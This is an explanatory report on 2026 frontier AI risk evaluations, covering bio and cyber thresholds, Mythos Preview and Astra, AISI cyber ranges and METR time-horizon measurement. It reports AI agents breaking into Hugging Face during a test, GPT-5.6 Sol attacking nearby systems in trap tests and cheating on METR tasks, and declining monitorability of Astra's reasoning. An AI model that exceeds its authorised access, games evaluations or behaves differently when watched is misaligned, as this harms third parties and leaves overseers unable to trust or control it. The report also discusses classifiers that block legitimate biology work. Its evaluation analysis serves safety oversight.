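CB-2 has also changed, from covering AI that can "significantly help" threat actors to covering AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic accepted that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift while falling short of the new threshold. The company describes the change as a clarification, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies. But a model that might have met the old wording does not meet the new one, even though its abilities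 are the same.

Fable, the general-use version of Anthropic's strongest model, still has more biology safeguards than Mythos, according to the company's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The same is true of version 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's classifiers still block most biology research tasks and pass the request to Claude Opus 5, an older model. Organisations can apply for access to Mythos through a life sciences vetting programme.

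Such broad blocks stop much legitimate work. In August, Anthropic cut biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms but continued to block virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 40% fewer biology blocks than version 5.1, and Anthropic says the protection is equally strong. Some of the people it has blocked were not novices. In September, the company announced that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

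## How did models outrun the cyber security tests of 2026, and what did developers do?

Testers can let a model attempt a real cyber attack, on an isolated computer or with the software owner's permission, but they can't run an equivalent test in biology. This mattered in 2026, when the strongest models reached the ceiling of many cyber security tests. Test scores led to the year's first precaution, in February, but by September OpenAI's main evidence was the flaws that its model had found in real software.

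### February: GPT-5.3-Codex sets off the alarm

On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, with the safeguards it reserves for High capability in cyber security. A model reaches High if it removes a bottleneck that limits how many attacks people can carry out, for example by running whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but added the safeguards because it couldn't rule this out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless wrote on X that this was the first model that "hits 'high'", according to Fortune (2026), which suggested that OpenAI had confirmed the capability.

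OpenAI had studied past cyber attacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced flaws, automating a whole attack, and working consistently enough to cause more damage or avoid detection. It chose a test for each skill and set a threshold on each. A model has to pass all three tests to count as High, but passing them doesn't prove that it is. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

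| Test | What counts as success | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag puzzles (break into a vulnerable program to find a hidden string) | At least one success in 12 attempts | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench (34 web applications with real flaws) | Average over 3 attempts | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range (15 simulated networks) | At least one success in 16 attempts | 53% | 80% |

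The largest gain was on the Cyber Range, but it may not have led to the High classification, because when a model has to pass every test, the smallest gain can decide the result. OpenAI had decided that GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of High because it wasn't consistent enough, which is what CVE-Bench measures. The new model gained only three points on CVE-Bench, or about three more successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be luck.

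The Cyber Range score is also a poor measure of reliability. A model gets 16 attempts at each simulated attack and needs only one success, so a model that succeeds in just 10% of attempts would still pass about 81% of the time. This rule is reasonable for a test meant to warn of danger, because real attackers can also try repeatedly. However, the simulated networks had no defenders to notice and stop an attack, and they contained fewer distractions than real networks.

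*Model Evaluation*, by Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.3-Codex before release, describes the model's High designation as a "conservative deployment posture". In Irregular's simulated network attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 100% for the general-purpose GPT-5.2, although the older models used a different harness. GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks.

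OpenAI therefore probably acted before the model was dangerous, as it had prepared to do. It had predicted in the system card for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that models would soon cross the High threshold. The precaution also placed fairly little burden on users. Logged-in users kept the model's cyber abilities by default while OpenAI monitored for misuse, and only frequent users of the riskier functions had to verify their identity.

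### April: Mythos Preview runs out of tests

Two months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had saturated nearly all of the company's cyber tests. The model solved all 35 of the tasks that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag puzzles, on every one of ten attempts. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws in open-source software, it scored 83%, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. A much higher score may not have been possible. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats CyberGym as essentially saturated because some of its descriptions are too vague and its instructions are unclear.

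Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public because of what the model had done to real software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic announced its decision on 7 April. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. It also offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

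Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to restrict the model. None of the policy's thresholds covers cyber attacks, and Anthropic said the policy was not the reason for the restriction. The company's managers could act on a danger the policy didn't cover, but they could also have released the model without breaking the policy.

Anthropic ran one direct comparison between its models on real software. It gave them known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser and asked them to write exploits, programs that use a flaw to do something the software should prevent. Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably over 250 trials, but nearly all its successes used the same two flaws, so the trials are weaker evidence than 250 independent ones would be. It still did better than the older models when Anthropic removed those two flaws.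 The test left out some of the browser's protections, so an exploit that worked there might not work against an ordinary user.

### The UK institute's simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview independently. Its hardest tests were cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps across all ten runs, which means about 18 in the seven it didn't finish. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

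In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the same range in 6 of 10 runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also reports that this version completed 3 of 10 runs on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial site that no model had completed before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs.

The rise from three finished runs to six is weak evidence of improvement on its own. If both versions were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least that large more than a third of the time. Counting only finished runs also magnifies small gains. If a run had 32 independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the share of runs finished from 30% to 60%. The first success on Cooling Tower is further evidence of a real improvement. AISI notes that its estimates can change with later versions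 of the same model, so a developer that tests only an early version may underestimate the capabilities of the version it releases.

A single finished run is strong evidence that a model can link the steps of an attack without human help, because it is unlikely to complete 32 connected steps by luck. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because its test ranges had no active defenders, lacked common defensive software, and did not penalize the model for actions that would have triggered an alert. In a real company, an alert in the third hour of a 20-hour attack could lead defenders to stop it.

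The results on the ranges may also understate what the model can do. AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and the results were still improving at that limit. An attacker with more money could let the model work for longer.

### Doubling times and a test with six long tasks

AISI also tracks progress with a separate set of shorter tasks. It uses them to estimate each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in expert working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. In a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 2.8 at the first rate and about 5.9 at the second.

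Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI says it is unclear whether these results are an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

AISI's tasks are too easy to settle the question. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and it always solved the sixth when AISI removed the limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare models, and accepts that this understates their ability.

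The trend before these two models is more certain. Its doubling time is 4.7 months, and it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. The two models probably did break from that trend, because both were well above it even with the low token limit, but the size of the break is very uncertain. AISI is now building harder ranges, including some with active defences.

### Was Mythos Preview really so far ahead?

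Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cyber benchmarks and had been released without catastrophe. Epoch AI found this comparison flawed because some of the tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and scores on several were close to the maximum. On newer benchmarks with room for higher scores, Mythos Preview was clearly better at writing exploits, and Epoch's cyber index put it about seven months ahead of the trend.

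The sceptics have a stronger case on finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, when it was inviting about 150 more organisations to join the project. But the partners had up to $100 million in credits to spend, and a bigger search finds more flaws with any model. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

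The developers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools to look for flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than the earlier tools. A proper measure of the model's advantage would require running old and new models on the same code with the same budget.

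Some outsiders accepted the restriction, including the software developer Simon Willison in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). An attacker has to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and there is good evidence that Mythos Preview is much better at this than earlier models. That supports the restriction even if the model isn't much better at finding flaws. But if older models could already find many of the same flaws, keeping Mythos Preview from the public gave defenders less time than the number of discoveries suggests.

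### August: a breach and a separate warning

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. In response, OpenAI paused some of its training and research while it improved containment and monitoring.

Then, on 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, which was still in development, had reached Critical, the level above High. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the conclusion to a few days of internal tests and to expert assessments. The announcement contained no scores, so outsiders could not check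 the conclusion.

OpenAI made several pauses that summer, and they had different causes.

| What OpenAI paused | Main reason | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face breach | In stages, as each kind of work became secure enough |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face breach | After two weeks |
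| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | New safety and security rules for training | 28 August |
| Work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | The finding that Astra might be Critical | As each kind of work met the rules |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links the two-week pause to the breach, although some of the paused training was Astra's. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cites both the breach and the evidence about Astra as reasons to slow down. The breach was something OpenAI's agents had actually done, and it exposed weak containment, whereas the warning about Astra came from tests of what a new model might be able to do.

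OpenAI's new controls required automated monitoring whenever Astra used tools. The company estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. If a monitor flagged a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. On 18 August, much of the work on Astra had yet to meet the new rules.

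### September: OpenAI names Astra Critical

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra did much better on it than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers.

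Even a perfect score on known flaws could not show that a model meets a definition that requires it to find unknown ones. In expert-led assessments, which provided more direct evidence, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and turned them into working exploits. This is strong evidence of a dangerous skill, but it does not show that Astra meets the full definition, which requires success against "many" critical systems without human help. OpenAI described only two targets, and experts led the assessments. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published.

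OpenAI released Astra that month but initially planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. In tests that tried to bypass the models' restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help, compared with 59% for Sol. Because Astra did not refuse about one request in twelve, OpenAI also uses classifiers to block misuse and applies stricter limits to users it considers high-risk.

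To test whether Astra would repeat the July breach, OpenAI gave it very hard tasks and left nearby systems open to attack. Sol tried to break into those systems in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. A model that recognises such a trap might behave better than it would elsewhere, so OpenAI also monitors Astra's actions and written reasoning. That reasoning may have become less useful, because Astra's system card reports a substantial decline in how well it can be monitored, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026).

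### GPT-6 Cyber and the tests that remain

On 5 November, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security professionals. It classed this model as Critical too and offered it only to approved users. Riley reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that, in response to the July breach, OpenAI trained it to stay within the targets a researcher has authorised.

Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber* reports that GPT-6 Cyber solved all 11 CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once, and Astra solved eight. In February, GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none, which made OpenAI's first precaution look early. Nine months later, a model had reached the test's maximum score, at least by the generous standard that one success counts as solving a scenario.

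Other tests are not yet saturated. On ExploitGym, which also tests exploit writing, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48% and Astra 42%. But Epoch AI, citing the benchmark's creators, estimates that only 60% to 70% of the tasks are solvable, so GPT-6 Cyber may already have solved about three-quarters of the solvable ones. On FrontierCyber, a harder test, GPT-6 Cyber solved 90 of 288 challenges and Astra solved 96. GPT-6 Cyber failed against every fully hardened target and solved none of the 15 hardest cases.

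Those failures are hard to reconcile with a Critical designation, which is supposed to describe success against well-protected systems. The test's makers and OpenAI may mean different things by "hardened". Or Astra may be able to defeat some well-protected software but not the best-protected, in which case the designation is still partly precautionary.

### Can companies police themselves?

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, ran the main tests, judged the results and decided that its safeguards were good enough. Anthropic made its decision about Mythos Preview outside its formal policy. Both companies sell access to their models, so critics can suspect them of playing down a risk to protect a launch. Critics can also suspect them of exaggerating a risk, because a reputation for dangerously capable models can be good publicity.

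The companies responded partly with outside testing. OpenAI published Irregular's results in February even though the results made OpenAI's precaution look less necessary, and in August it promised to let government agencies and safety organisations test Astra. AISI's results are probably the best independent support for Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview. Anthropic has acknowledged that its judgements about capability increasingly depend on subjective opinion, and called it alarming that the industry lacks stronger mechanisms to ensure safety.

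Flaws found in real software are easier to verify than a company's opinion of its own model, because the people who maintain the software can confirm them. In April, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes for many unfixed flaws. Each hash is a string of characters calculated from the details of a flaw, but it doesn't reveal them. Once a fix is ready and Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the hash.

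In October, Anthropic opened its strongest models to more security professionals through three access tiers, with fewer automatic blocks for those who qualify. The company decides who qualifies, and outsiders have no comparable way to check who should get access.

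## What happened when tests of AI research ability stopped ruling anything out?

Developers also test how well their models can do AI research, because they fear a feedback loop. A model that speeds up AI research could help build a more capable successor, which would speed up the research further. Anthropic mainly worries that progress would outpace its methods of assessing and reducing risk. It also treats skill in AI research as an early warning. A model that could run AI research on its own might soon do the same in other fields, and if it had goals its developers never intended, it would have many opportunities to pursue them.

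Until February 2026, Anthropic's main threshold for this danger was AI R&D-4, which covered models that could do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights, which it was already doing, and write a case that identified the risks from a model with misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

### How the research tasks ran out

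A researcher may spend weeks on a project, but an automated test needs a task that a model can finish in hours and a program can score. Anthropic therefore tested parts of a researcher's job. In one suite of tasks, the model had to improve machine-learning code or build software, usually to a standard set by an expert's solution. A second suite contained scaled-down versions of projects Anthropic's researchers had worked on. Anthropic reasoned that if a model couldn't do most of the second suite, it couldn't do the whole job.

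Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) and its *System Card: Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) report these results, among others.

| Task | Threshold | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy computing | 100× | 252× | 427× |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4× | 17× | 34× |
| Train a simulated four-legged robot | 12 | 19.5 | 21.0 |
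| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language (complex tests) | 90% | 69% | 66% |
| Forecast a time series, hard version (error, so lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.71 | 5.86 |
| Second suite (weighted average) | 0.6 | 0.604 | 0.612 |

In November 2025, Opus 4.5 passed the threshold on the second suite by 0.004, and Anthropic considered most of the first suite saturated or close to it. The company still judged the model to be below AI R&D-4, because it expected the model to lose direction over several weeks and to collaborate poorly. To support this judgement, it surveyed 18 employees, most of them among the heaviest internal users of Claude Code, its programming tool. None thought that Opus 4.5 could fully automate the job. But the standard was low, because Anthropic required only that fewer than half think so and that the median estimate of the productivity gain be below threefold.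 Eight of the 18 could have said yes without changing the result.

Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 and reached a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental harness. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to reach even 300-fold. With the standard harness, the model's best was 190-fold, less than the 252-fold that Anthropic had reported for Opus 4.5. Anthropic took the difference between the two harnesses as a sign that its tools were holding the model back. That makes it harder to rule out a capability, because somebody may build better tools after the test.

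Neither model reached the threshold on the complex compiler tests or the hard forecasting task. Those failures may not be enough to clear the models, because a good junior researcher might also fail the compiler task, which Anthropic estimates at about 40 hours of human work. Anthropic didn't rely on the failures. It declared most of its automated research tests saturated and said it would stop using the first suite.

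### A survey of 16 employees

Because the automated tests could no longer rule anything out, Anthropic based its judgement of Opus 4.6 mainly on another survey. It asked 16 technical employees whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given a better harness and better tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do it.

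Several of those last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one, such as saying that Opus 4.6 would probably fail at week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

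The employees' comments were more informative than the count. Some said that Opus 4.6 had finished week-long tasks in less than a day with some human guidance. They also said that it lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans when it learnt something new, and lost track of large bodies of code. Separately, Anthropic reviewed how its staff used the model and found many real research tasks that it had failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. These failures are the right kind of evidence for ruling out that the model could replace such a researcher, because a replacement would have to do those tasks. But Anthropic didn't publish the number of failures, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence is.

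Anthropic acknowledged that its case for ruling out that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold was "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected that models in the near future could cross it. As a precaution, it promised to publish the written case about misaligned goals that the policy would have required if Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with releasing the model under its existing safeguards but argued that the system for making such decisions had broken down, and that every other company's system was worse.

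### What METR found in the questionnaire

Anthropic used the survey again in its February 2026 Risk Report, as the main support for a broader claim. It argued that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed this argument with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material. In May, METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

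The survey's most serious problem was its answer options. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that the lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 40% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 1%. If all 16 had put it at 40%, which is not very low, the result would still have been a unanimous "unlikely". METR recommended adding an option for less than 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

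The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, the safety level linked to the threshold, and the key question appeared under a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic then followed up only with the employees whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-up could not catch anyone who had answered "unlikely" by mistake. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard to change their answers, but it saw only summaries of those conversations.

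One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, but Anthropic had counted this person among those who thought the model fell short. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no clear answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in a revised report. METR also doubted that employees could judge this reliably, because its own randomised trials with software developers had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers about AI's effect on people's work.

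METR's broadest objection would apply even to a perfect survey. A model doesn't have to replace researchers completely to speed up progress. If AI systems wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, research could still become much faster. (Anthropic's policy now has a threshold for accelerated progress, which the company declared met in November 2026.)

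METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Anthropic had privately shown METR examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of internal use, which helped but weren't enough. METR's conclusion also depended on its own evaluations and on months of public use without any credible report that Opus 4.6 had largely automated a dangerous field of science.

The months of public use are fairly good evidence that the model couldn't replace researchers, since a model that could would be valuable to many people and hard to keep quiet about. But this evidence didn't exist in February, when Anthropic had to decide whether to release the model, and it can never exist for a model that a developer keeps from the public. The remaining evidence is METR's evaluations, which were also having problems.

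### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, and averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no successful attempt to go by, a researcher estimates the time. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

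p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The curve has the same form as the one that relates ability to benchmark scores, with ln h as the model's ability and ln t as the task's difficulty. When t equals h the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any other success rate:

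t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took the values for Opus 4.6 from METR's data file. The 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon only about 70 minutes, which implies a success curve with a slope of about 0.6. On this curve, the model succeeds on about 81% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks.

These times describe how hard the tasks are, measured by how long a capable newcomer would need, not how long the model works. Someone who already knows the project would usually be faster, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do 12 hours of an experienced employee's work.

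The first estimates, from 2025, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and suggested that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, mostly because of the new tasks.

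### Why the tasks ran out

To estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Its suite has about 230 tasks, none of which takes a person more than 30 hours. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, which made it difficult to set an upper limit on its ability (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Metavert gives the 95% confidence interval for its horizon as 5.3 to 60.6 hours. At the bottom of that range, Opus 4.6 is about level with the models before it, and at the top it can do more than a week's work.

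With so few long tasks, the estimate depends heavily on details that should matter little. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a METR researcher changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. That made the model's record strictly better, but its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower. A shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, and there are hardly any long tasks to correct the estimate.

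| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | Falls from 12 to 9 hours |
| Use only the tasks that METR keeps private | Falls from 12 to about 7 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | Falls by roughly 25% to 40% |

Almost all of the drop from public to private tasks came from a handful of public tasks in machine-learning research. Opus 4.5 had never succeeded on one of them, and Opus 4.6 always did. METR's researcher suspects that this shows how much a few tasks can move the result. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, which could also have explained the drop, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the material behind the scores.

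Errors in the human completion times tend to inflate long time horizons, because the tasks that appear longest are more likely to be ones whose length METR has overestimated. About 80% of the researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of the true time, so errors can be large. Most of the reasonable changes to the analysis lowered the horizons of recent models, though the results stayed within the very wide uncertainty intervals.

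METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, but only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks were that long. Repeating the tasks adds little precision, because a model tends to solve a given task either every time or never. If this were true of all five long tasks, a measured success rate of 50% on them would have a standard error of about 22 percentage points. METR now warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

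Cheating was a further problem when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR got three different horizons for the model, depending on how it counted the runs in which Sol cheated. Suppose that in ten runs at some task length, a model succeeds honestly in four, cheats in three and fails in three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if METR drops those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. If the curve relating success to task length had a slope like that of Opus 4.6, moving from 40% to 70%, with an equal shift in logits at every other length, would multiply the horizon by about eight.

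### Longer tasks, and tasks that need judgement

METR published results from a new suite on 20 November 2026. The suite, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended. Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The two figures fit the earlier results fairly well. If Opus 4.6 really had a horizon of 12 hours in February, that rate of doubling would give about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI released Astra.

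The models did much worse when the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks can still provide some evidence that a model couldn't replace a researcher, whereas Anthropic's suites no longer could. They provide less evidence that a model couldn't speed up research, since people can supply the judgement.

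Some critics think time horizons are weak evidence of how well models do real work of any length. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a computer can score every task in the original suite, that no task involves working with others, and that mistakes rarely have consequences. He also considers the group of human testers too small and unrepresentative. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that models manage much shorter tasks in real research and improve more slowly there. Part of that gap may come from employees giving harder work to better models, which would hide some of the progress.

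METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, but they can still help rule out an ability. A model that fails well-specified tasks will probably fail messy ones too, so a short time horizon is good evidence that a model can't do a researcher's job. METR's old suite was therefore most useful for safety while models still failed a large part of it.

### From pass marks to written arguments

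Anthropic began to abandon pass marks before it changed its policy. When it released Opus 4.5, it committed to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It could then comply with the policy without deciding whether each model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold.

Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, extended this approach to the other dangers. It relied on the arguments in Risk Reports instead of a fixed set of safeguards for each capability level. It also added Frontier Safety Roadmaps, in which Anthropic sets out how it plans to improve its safeguards. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead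 over a competitor.

The system cards give reasonable grounds for abandoning the pass marks. Anthropic had called Opus 4.6 a "gray zone" case, and a rule that forces a yes-or-no answer in such cases can halt work unnecessarily or clear a dangerous model. The argument for weakening the promise to pause is that if Anthropic stopped alone, less careful developers could take the lead, and the world might be no safer.

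In a close race nobody has a significant lead, so under the competition argument the promise is weakest when a company is under the most pressure to cut corners. The loss of pass marks is also a drawback, even though the old ones had stopped working. A developer that writes its argument after the tests can choose which evidence to stress, and it has not named a score in advance that it would be embarrassed to miss.

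Much then depends on whether outsiders can test the argument. METR found the weak points in the survey and prompted a correction, which it could hardly have done if it had seen only a pass mark. But its review appeared about three months after Opus 4.6 was released, and METR had no power to delay the model. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it made no redactions. By November Anthropic was less open, and for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

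## Can the speed of progress be a warning in its own right?

For their November assessment, METR's staff studied whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. A developer can ask this question even if it has no usable test for a particular danger, and the answer affects how much time it has. Suppose models gain 15 points a year on some ability scale. A developer that reviews its risks every six months has to allow for a gain of 7.5 points between reviews. If the rate doubles, the gain between reviews is 15 points, and a 10-point safety margin is no longer enough.

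To compare the speed of progress across several years, researchers need a scale that still works after individual benchmarks saturate. The best-known such scale is Epoch AI's capability index, ECI. Anthropic calculates its own version, AECI, from public and internal benchmarks, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

### How a capability index outlasts its benchmarks

ECI rests on the logistic model, with C for an AI model's ability, D for a benchmark's difficulty and α for its slope:

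score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. An AI model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, as long as enough models have scores that link the easy benchmarks to the hard ones. In this invented example, every slope is 1 and the researchers have set the difficulty of test A to 0.

| AI model | Score on test A | Score on test B | Ability |
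|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | Not tested | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New | Not tested | 88% | 5 |

Only the middle model took both tests. Its 88% on A puts it 2 logits above A's difficulty, and its 27% on B puts it 1 logit below B's, so B is 3 logits harder than A. The new model is 2 logits above B and therefore 5 above A. It would have scored about 99% on A, and the researchers could have learnt very little from that score.

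The link can also introduce an error. Suppose the middle model had seen some of test A's answers in training, and would otherwise have scored 73%. Its true ability would be 1, test B would be only 2 logits harder than A, and the new model's ability would be 4 instead of 5. Every later model tested only on B would also be rated one logit too high. A real index uses dozens of benchmarks and many models, so some of these errors cancel out, but not if most developers start training heavily for the same kind of test at the same time.

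The mix of tests matters too. If models improve fastest at programming, and programming tests make up more of the index as older tests saturate, the index can speed up even if progress in every field is steady. The same effect appears in company revenue, another possible measure of acceleration. The leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. The total sped up because Anthropic's share of it grew, and neither company had to grow faster than before.

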